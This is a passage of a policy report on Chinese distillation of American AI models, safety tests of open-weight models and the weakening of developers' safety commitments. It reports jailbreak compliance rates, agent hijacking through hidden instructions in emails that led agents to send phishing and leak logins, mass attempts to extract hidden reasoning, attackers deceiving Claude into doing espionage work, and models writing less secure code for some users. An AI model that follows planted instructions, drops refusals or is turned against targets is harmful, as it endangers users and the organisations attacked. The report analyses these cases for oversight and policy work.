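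Many cases fall between permitted use and covert copying. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate and refine training material for smaller Qwen models. They did this openly, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's terms allowed it. Chinese developers have recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to a person who spoke to Reuters.

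### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused the company of training a competing model on outputs from OpenAI's API. Kotasthane and colleagues add that Microsoft's security team reportedly detected accounts linked to DeepSeek extracting data on a large scale. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

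The evidence comes from account records that outsiders cannot inspect. If the records are accurate, they show that DeepSeek collected the answers, but not how much the answers improved its models. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning rather than to copying.

In September 2026, three American security agencies pointed out that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The objection is fair, but the figure is for DeepSeek's V3 model, which came out in December 2024, and the agencies date DeepSeek's distillation campaigns from late that year. Copying could therefore more easily have contributed to the later R1 model, or to the last stages of V3's training, than to the bulk of it.

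### Anthropic's figures

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, it had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

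| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Up to February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Up to February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Up to February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
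| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

In February, MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for less than 1%. The later figures are much larger, partly because the campaigns grew and perhaps also because Anthropic got better at finding them. The count for Alibaba also rose quickly. In June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June and called Alibaba's campaign the "largest known distillation attack" against its models.

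A developer gets fewer useful training examples than exchanges, because an AI agent may need hundreds of exchanges to finish one programming job and the developer will throw many of the results away. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to build its training systems and to help with research on model design, which would help a competitor even if it never trained a model on Claude's answers. However, the Shanghai project needed only 5,000 answers, and Anthropic says that in its own experiments distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

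Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using network addresses, request data and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Some of the best evidence is against MiniMax, because Anthropic was watching before MiniMax released the model in question. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. An ordinary customer might also switch to a better model, but the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published product plans.

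According to Anthropic, Moonshot also passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days and says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If this is true, Moonshot deceived its customers, and Kimi's reputation may be partly based on Claude's answers.

TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded by the time it published. Anthropic has a financial interest in the accusations, since action against distillation would protect its sales. But OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, and the security agencies later named some of the same companies. It would be surprising if all of them had mistaken ordinary customers for copiers.

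### Kimi K3 and the government's accusations

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop the new model. "We have information," he wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that he described a sophisticated internal platform for large-scale distillation and accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. He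 could have meant hidden statistical patterns in the text, or that some Chinese models call themselves Claude.

Kratsios's claim about Fable is harder to support than the general claim that Moonshot copied Claude. Anthropic says only one distillation case in its September report involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. That case was probably Zhipu's, since Infobae reports that Zhipu tried Fable first, found it too well defended, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus. Kratsios may have had information Anthropic did not publish.

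Moonshot had time to do some copying of Fable, but not enough for much of K3's training to have depended on it. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline on 12 June for nearly three weeks, so Moonshot had about two weeks of access between the model's return and K3's launch. At the peak rate Anthropic measured for Alibaba, almost 3 million exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected about 40 million in two weeks. That could be enough to improve a model's coding in the last stage of training.

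China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The denial is too broad, because Alibaba researchers had published an example of such distillation the year before. In private talks with American officials in Chengdu that July, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific promises.

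The accusation became more formal on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies matched each company to the models it had allegedly copied. For example, they accused Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. None of the six responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

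The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they did not say that Beijing ordered them. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies encouraged distillation for industrial uses, but the government documents that Reuters reviewed did not instruct companies to distil American models. Beijing wants small, cheap models for its factories, and companies can also make those by distilling Chinese models.

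### Independent tests of the models

Researchers outside the companies have looked for signs of copying in the models. Greenblatt found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude when asked what it was, and Kotasthane and colleagues take such answers as a hint of distillation. A model trained on many of Claude's answers might well learn to call itself Claude.

The model could also have learned the name elsewhere. People have posted many conversations with Claude online, and training data collected from web pages will include some of them. Moonshot might also have used data from another open model that had learned from Claude. If a tester uses Moonshot's hosted service, Claude itself may be answering, given what Anthropic says about relayed requests. Running the published weights on an independent machine rules out only that last possibility. A model that calls itself Kimi could still have been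 trained on Claude's outputs, since a careful copier would remove Claude's name from the data.

In an April 2026 study, Yang and colleagues compared how models use tools. By their measure, Kimi K2 resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely than Claude models resembled one another. This similarity is more informative about copying than a model calling itself by a rival's name, because tool-use habits would be harder to remove from the training data than a name.

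But similar training can produce similar habits. Many programmers use AI models through Claude Code, so a rival that wants its model to work well there has reason to make it behave like Claude, and could do so by training it on the same kinds of task. Anthropic also changes its training between versions, so Claude models may differ from one another, which would make it easier for a rival's model to resemble one of them more closely than other Claude models do. Moonshot published the first K2 in July 2025, about two months before Sonnet 4.5 came out, so any direct copying would have had to involve an earlier Claude model or a later version of K2.

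Neither test can show whether a developer broke any terms. The tests and the account records together make it likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but they do not measure how much of Kimi's ability came from those answers.

### How much copying explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered just as much. Fedasiuk wants the government to act against the copying but expects that ending it would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He credits Moonshot with developing its own method for making many agents work together.

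K3's results don't show whether it was built by copying American models. Just after K3 topped the coding leaderboard of the ranking service Arena, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the belief that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. A pure imitation should not beat the original, but a developer can train a model on the best answers from several others and then improve it by reinforcement learning. One might expect a mixture of copying and good research to produce a model that, like K3, leads in website coding and trails in most other things.

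The most direct evidence would come from training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the two. Only the developers could do this with their actual data, and they have little reason to publish the results.

### What copying does to the incentive to invest

Copying lowers what a leader earns from each improvement, because part of the improvement soon reappears in a rival's product. Suppose a better model lets the leader earn an extra amount every month until something newer replaces it. Once a rival has copied part of the improvement, customers will pay extra only for the rest. The leader then earns

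**extra revenue = monthly gain × [lag + (1 − share copied) × (months on sale − lag)]**

where the lag is the number of months before the copy appears. With invented figures, take a monthly gain of $100 million, twelve months on sale and a development cost of $900 million. Without copying, the leader earns $1.2 billion and the improvement pays. If a rival copies 60% of it after four months, the leader earns $720 million and would have done better not to develop it. The improvement breaks even if the copy takes seven months to appear.

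The leader can try to protect its return by hiding the model's reasoning, which reduces the share that rivals can copy but makes it harder for honest customers to check an answer. It can also check who its customers are, which may delay copying but loses it some customers. Delaying the release helps only if the leader can use the model in the meantime, for instance in its own research, because the model earns no fees until someone can buy it. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the general public.

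So far, the leaders show no obvious sign of investing less. Anthropic promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars in the same period that it reported the copying. A leader that stops improving its models loses its advantage to copiers, which pushes it to keep spending. A leader might have spent even more if copying were impossible, but its accounts would not show that.

Copying lowers a follower's cost of producing a model worth releasing, and so affects whether it trains one at all. Suppose training costs 120 and a release would bring in 80. The follower won't train the model unless it can cut the cost. If copying a leading model's answers reduces the cost to 50, the follower trains the model, publishes it and gains 30. Other developers can then distil the published model without an OpenAI or Anthropic account.

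A follower that depends on copying also has less reason to want the leader badly weakened. It will need a better model to copy next, and if OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer afford to train one, it would have to do more of the work itself. D, the value of the leader's loss, is therefore smaller for a copier and might be negative. This weakens the case that the accused companies publish their models mainly to ruin the leaders.

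### Countermeasures and where the copiers went

Anthropic has built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use, shares its findings with other laboratories and cloud companies, and has tightened checks on the types of account that copiers exploited most. It also returns a coded reference instead of Claude's raw reasoning. One developer tested more than 12,000 requests designed to extract that reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic announced stronger defences in October.

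The government has mostly used publicity and diplomacy. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to TechRadar, and Bessent threatened sanctions against developers that had built their models through theft. In their September advisory, the security agencies recommended that providers share intelligence and suggested that they subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that honest customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This could also give all customers a reason to prefer a model they can run themselves.

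When one company makes its models harder to copy, copiers can turn to another company's. In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to distil Google's latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs harder to copy. A follower needs only one capable model with weak defences. Anthropic therefore gains less from paying to protect Claude if Gemini remains easy to copy, which gives it good reason to ask for action across the industry.

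### Whether Chinese developers have slowed

Reports of a slowdown in November gave two causes. Tom's Hardware cited a claim that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and another that DeepSeek was struggling now that American models hide more of their reasoning. Only the second claim concerns distillation, and each rests on press reports about one company.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in early November, was only about two months behind the leaders by Raschka's measure, so defences against copying had not caused a general slowdown by then. However, Moonshot had probably done most of the model's training before Anthropic strengthened its defences in October. The American rule of 16 November on renting chips abroad came too late to affect the model.

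Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls should also limit copying. Reuters points out that copying reduces the damage from chip controls, because a developer can get some of the benefit of another company's computing. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, the pattern may help to distinguish the effects of a chip shortage from those of better defences against distillation. A chip shortage should delay large training runs and limit how many customers a developer can serve. Better defences should first weaken the skills Anthropic says the copiers wanted most, such as reasoning, coding and tool use, even at companies like Alibaba that have plenty of computing power. The move to Gemini could hide that effect while Google's models remain easier to copy.

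## Tests of how easily models can be made to cause harm

Government agencies, developers and security companies have tried to measure how much it matters that copied and downloaded models lack the safeguards of a hosted service. Some tests measure how readily a model complies with harmful requests, and others measure how well it can carry them out. Both matter because a model that complies but lacks skill is of little use to a criminal, and users can retrain a capable open model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

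### Compliance and hijacking in Chinese models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

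CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while working, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

Business customers have a stronger reason to care about whether an agent can be hijacked than about whether a model refuses to help criminals. If someone hijacks an agent, the company that deployed it may have its own passwords stolen, whereas fraud committed with a model's help usually harms a stranger.

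Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has the strengths and weaknesses one would expect from a developer that thinks this way. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. Against attacks tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Security companies write exploits for legitimate reasons, so Z.ai could have lost customers if the model refused that work. This is a guess about Z.ai's priorities, based on one model.

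CAISI's comparisons don't separate the effects of nationality and openness. In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, the American models were all closed and had their filters on, while the Chinese models ran on CAISI's own servers with no added safeguards. Users would normally encounter the models in these forms, but testing a self-hosted American open model would have shown how much of the difference came from openness. CAISI included gpt-oss, an American open model, in 2025, but its summary gives only a combined figure for the American models.

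CAISI also has an interest in the results, since its job includes securing American leadership in AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the 2025 report showed that "American AI dominates". In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but CAISI (2026) was less favorable to American AI, finding DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven tests. Politics may affect when results are published more than it affects the findings. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

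Compliance rates do not measure harm. CAISI's biology test scores whether a model answers and how detailed the answer is, but not whether it is correct. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker could get past a refusal and still learn less.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Testing a model as released reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before the company released it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing, with little loss of ability, and then trained versions for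 biology and for cyberattacks.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It did better than human experts on some written questions but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, it scored one point above the closed model o3 on one and below it on the others. The cyber version hardly improved and scored below o3. Neither model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

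OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as High if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had already rated o3 below High, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High either.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models already scored about as high as the version OpenAI planned to release, so the researchers judged the marginal risk of releasing it to be small. The Chinese releases had made it easier for OpenAI to justify its own. The researchers advise developers to consider absolute risk too, because small increases in risk can add up.

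OpenAI chose most of the tests, set the threshold and wanted to publish the model. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity non-profit, helped with four more biology tests, on which the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models, so they probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But they may also have missed better ways to bring out gpt-oss's abilities.

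Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to have helped little. OpenAI roughly halved the biological data in some of the sources for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount.

The study also affects how to interpret CAISI's figures, because a model's refusal rate makes little difference to an attacker who can retrain it. Refusals matter more against people who can only type a request.

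### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

Open models have become much better at cyberattacks since gpt-oss. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, which require anything from little security experience to more than ten years of it. AISI also used simulated networks, including a company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

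| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | British short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | British simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | American cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | American tests in all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | British short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
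| DeepSeek V4-Pro | American tests in all fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The estimate of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 seven months earlier, and it was not a leading model for cyberattacks even then.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It does not predict that the gap will keep narrowing, because in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps it had recorded. AISI has no model to sell, but it relies on developers for early access to closed models and on open weights for some of its research.

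Kimi K3 was the next open-weight model to be tested in this way. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. K3 was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never built an exploit that would let an attacker run code of their choice, while the most capable models built one for about 20 of the flaws.

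K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gets it into the network and tells it to attack. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean K3 would succeed against a well-run company. The agencies switched off the American models' filters to measure the models' full ability. Members of the public would get less help from those models, so for an ordinary attacker K3 is less far behind them in practice than the scores suggest.

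Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Cheap attempts are most useful for searching public code for flaws, where failure has no consequences, whereas every failed attempt on a live network may alert the defenders. Wallace and colleagues made the same distinction when they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve three-quarters of their professional-level challenges.

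### What monitoring revealed in the GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, then used it to look for weaknesses at about thirty organisations, help break in and sort stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

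Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the following ten days, it worked out how far the operation reached, closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Moonshot could not have done the same with someone running a downloaded copy of Kimi. But monitoring did not prevent the first break-ins. This account also comes from Anthropic, which benefits commercially if people believe monitoring works, and which published few technical details that outsiders could use to check it.

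Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its work. In a simulation, the testers' software can detect at once whether a step has succeeded, but real attackers have to find that out for themselves.

GTG-1002 could have used DeepSeek or Qwen for free, with no foreign company watching. It used Claude, a closed American model, presumably because Claude's greater ability mattered more to the attackers than weak safeguards. At the time, the best open models were six to ten months behind on cyberattacks. A similar group might choose differently now that K3 can sometimes complete a whole simulated attack, and the public might never find out.

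### Customers and blame

It is unclear whether weak safeguards attract customers. CAISI found DeepSeek's safeguards weak in 2025, and found that downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January of that year, but DeepSeek's low prices and sudden fame are enough to explain the rise. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* also attributes American developers' interest in Chinese models to low prices. According to CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, had far fewer early downloads than gpt-oss, an American one with stricter training.

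There is also no good evidence that poor test results drive businesses away. The download figures do not separate companies from hobbyists, and companies may not test what they buy. Just Security reports that two large coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have added models from Z.ai to their products. Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the open Chinese models it hosts and leaves safety testing to the customer. If customers don't test the models either, a developer that improves its defences against hijacking may gain few sales from it until an attack makes the news.

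When someone misuses a modified open model, it is hard to decide who is to blame. One company may have trained the model, a stranger may have removed its refusals and posted the result, a cloud company may have hosted it, and someone else may have used it. Each of them can blame another, and investigators may not even be able to identify the model.

Anthropic, by contrast, used its records to link a specific attack to Claude, then published the story and got some of the blame. A count of known incidents would therefore make Claude look more dangerous than an open model that people had misused just as often. The risk of blame gives a closed developer a reason to stop misuse, but also a reason to keep quiet about it. The developer of an open model has less reason to worry about blame unless it also has a large business to protect. OpenAI does, which may help explain why it tested gpt-oss so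 thoroughly.

### Whether some models write weaker code for some users

Several studies have looked for a more subtle danger, that a model might write less secure programs for people its makers' government dislikes. The American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant description of the customer. Another AI model judged how secure the code was. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no description, and 27.2% of the time when the code was described as being for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

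CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow Beijing's political line may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which unintentionally affected its code. CrowdStrike's first figures, from September 2025, support this explanation. According to The Decoder, they showed flaws in over 42% of the code for projects linked to Islamic State. Beijing and Washington both oppose Islamic State, so this looks more like a general reaction to disapproved groups than a plan to sabotage China's opponents.

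The effect may be weaker than it looks. CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions with 250 responses each, and does not say whether it allowed for some looking bad by luck. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, gives a baseline of 16% for a Western model, close to DeepSeek's 19%. But CrowdStrike did not publish the Western models' rates with the same political descriptions, which would have shown whether the effect was specific to DeepSeek.

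In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, LessWrong user gersonkroiz reports failing to reproduce the result. The test ran each of 20 tasks five times with each of three descriptions, two from CrowdStrike and one neutral, and found no noticeable difference. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replicators had no security background. The test was also too small. With 100 responses per description, it had about a three in ten chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual level of statistical significance.

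The consulting company Booz Allen (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and four Chinese models: Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to be in the United States, especially in government. Kimi K2.5 did not, and performed best overall. According to its technical appendix, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs because the models refused so often. That averages seven or eight scored runs for each model under each of the 27 conditions. The refusals may also have distorted the comparison, if models refused different kinds of task for different users.

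Booz Allen does much of its business with the American government, including in cybersecurity, so it has an interest in finding such risks. But it acknowledges in *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* that it has no proof the flaws are intentional. Claude was the only American model it tested, so the results could not show how an American open-weight model would behave.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) partly fills that gap. It gave gpt-oss-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 demographic details about the user and found no systematic pattern in security flaws for either model. The number of problems in the gpt-oss code still ranged from 34 to 71 depending on the user, compared with 48 when no details were given. The highest count is 48% above the count with no details, a larger proportional rise than CrowdStrike found for Tibet. Differences of that size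 can evidently appear without a systematic pattern. But almost all of these problems were minor, and the study did not test political descriptions like CrowdStrike's.

### What a state can check in a foreign model

The political bias of some Chinese models is much better established than any bias in their code. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers with those of other, mostly Western, models and found that R1 stood out on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics but not on 100 questions about American politics.

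The version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not stand out on the Chinese topics either. How a company hosts a model can evidently change the model's behaviour, so a government should test the version it intends to use.

Open weights also let researchers look inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for comparing the internal workings of two models. It found a feature, or recurring pattern of activity, in both R1 and Qwen3 that was linked to agreement with the Chinese government. The researchers strengthened or weakened the feature and had Claude score how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model, and its developer can change it without telling them. A government that cannot build its own model and worries about hidden behaviour therefore has some reason to prefer a foreign open model to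 a foreign closed one.

Testers can find a political bias they expect more easily than a flaw that appears only after a rare phrase, and a model could pass a few thousand tests and still have such a flaw. None of these studies found deliberate sabotage. CAISI's hijacking results give governments a more immediate reason for caution, because an outside attacker can exploit that weakness whatever the developer intended. A government could keep vulnerable models out of sensitive systems, or add its own defences and retrain an open model. An article in Just Security goes further and calls for the US government to use test results as grounds for restricting Chinese models. It also calls for the United States to weaken China's AI developers, so a restriction justified by security could serve a competitive aim as well.

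## How rivalry has affected safety commitments at the leading developers

Many customers never test the models they buy, so safety depends heavily on the rules that the leading developers have written for themselves. Following those rules costs money. A company that delays a model for more testing gives its competitors time to sell theirs, and one that blocks suspicious requests annoys some honest customers. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that some Claude users objected to the guardrails on Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026.

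### Safeguards that depend on what competitors do

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At least six of these organisations consider other developers' models when they judge how much risk their own would add, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London.

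| Company | When it might require weaker safeguards or see less risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | Another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models are about as capable and have weaker security |
| Meta | The harm would happen even without this particular model |
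| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools already give similar help |

*Policies in force in October 2025*

Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI set stricter conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, it would have to confirm rigorously that the other developer's were weaker and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it.

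These clauses apply the idea of marginal risk, and their reasoning is sensible but limited. When a follower publishes a strong model, a leader's safeguards prevent less additional harm, which gives the leader a reason to relax them, whether or not the follower intended this.

But Williams and colleagues doubt that a developer can know when the reasoning applies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards while unsure whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. A company knows even less about a competitor's model, because the competitor may exaggerate its abilities or keep some of its safeguards secret. And a company that wants to cut costs may conclude too readily that others are careless.

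Even when the comparison is correct, total risk stays the same only if would-be attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. An attacker who has used ChatGPT for years may never find out that a downloadable model would answer requests that ChatGPT refuses, and may have no server to run it on. He would benefit if OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's safeguards.

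The harm from accidents such as bad medical advice also grows with the number of people exposed, whatever other developers do. Williams and colleagues give an example of loss of control in which one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and a second model like it could double the overall probability.

The law may restrain companies more than the clauses suggest. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spent his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its negligence, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable. A developer that removed its safeguards because a competitor had none could hardly claim that it did not foresee the danger.

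### How small increases accumulate

One careless developer could cause standards to fall suddenly by giving all the others a reason to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer limits this only slightly. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of harmful attempts and a competitor's stopped 50%, OpenAI could weaken its own to 51% and still keep that promise. It would also have to argue that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

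Standards could also fall slowly. Suppose the total risk from all models starts at 100 and three firms relax their safeguards one after another, each raising the existing risk by 5%.

| | Total risk | Increase the firm sees | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 105.0 | 5% | 5% |
| Second firm | 110.3 | 5% | 10.3% |
| Third firm | 115.8 | 5% | 15.8% |

Each firm can truthfully report that it added only 5%, but the total has risen by about 16%, and after ten such steps it would have risen by 63%. If every firm had to measure the total against the original 100, and the largest acceptable increase was 5%, the first firm would have used up the whole allowance.

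OpenAI's researchers used a moving baseline when they judged gpt-oss against the open models available at the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a fixed one. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons depends on what a well-funded team could do without rare experts, compared with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents the slow rise in accepted risk that a moving one allows, but it becomes harder to defend over time because a developer might end up withholding abilities that anyone has been able to download for years.

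### Anthropic's new policy on pausing

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it gave up the unconditional promise to pause.

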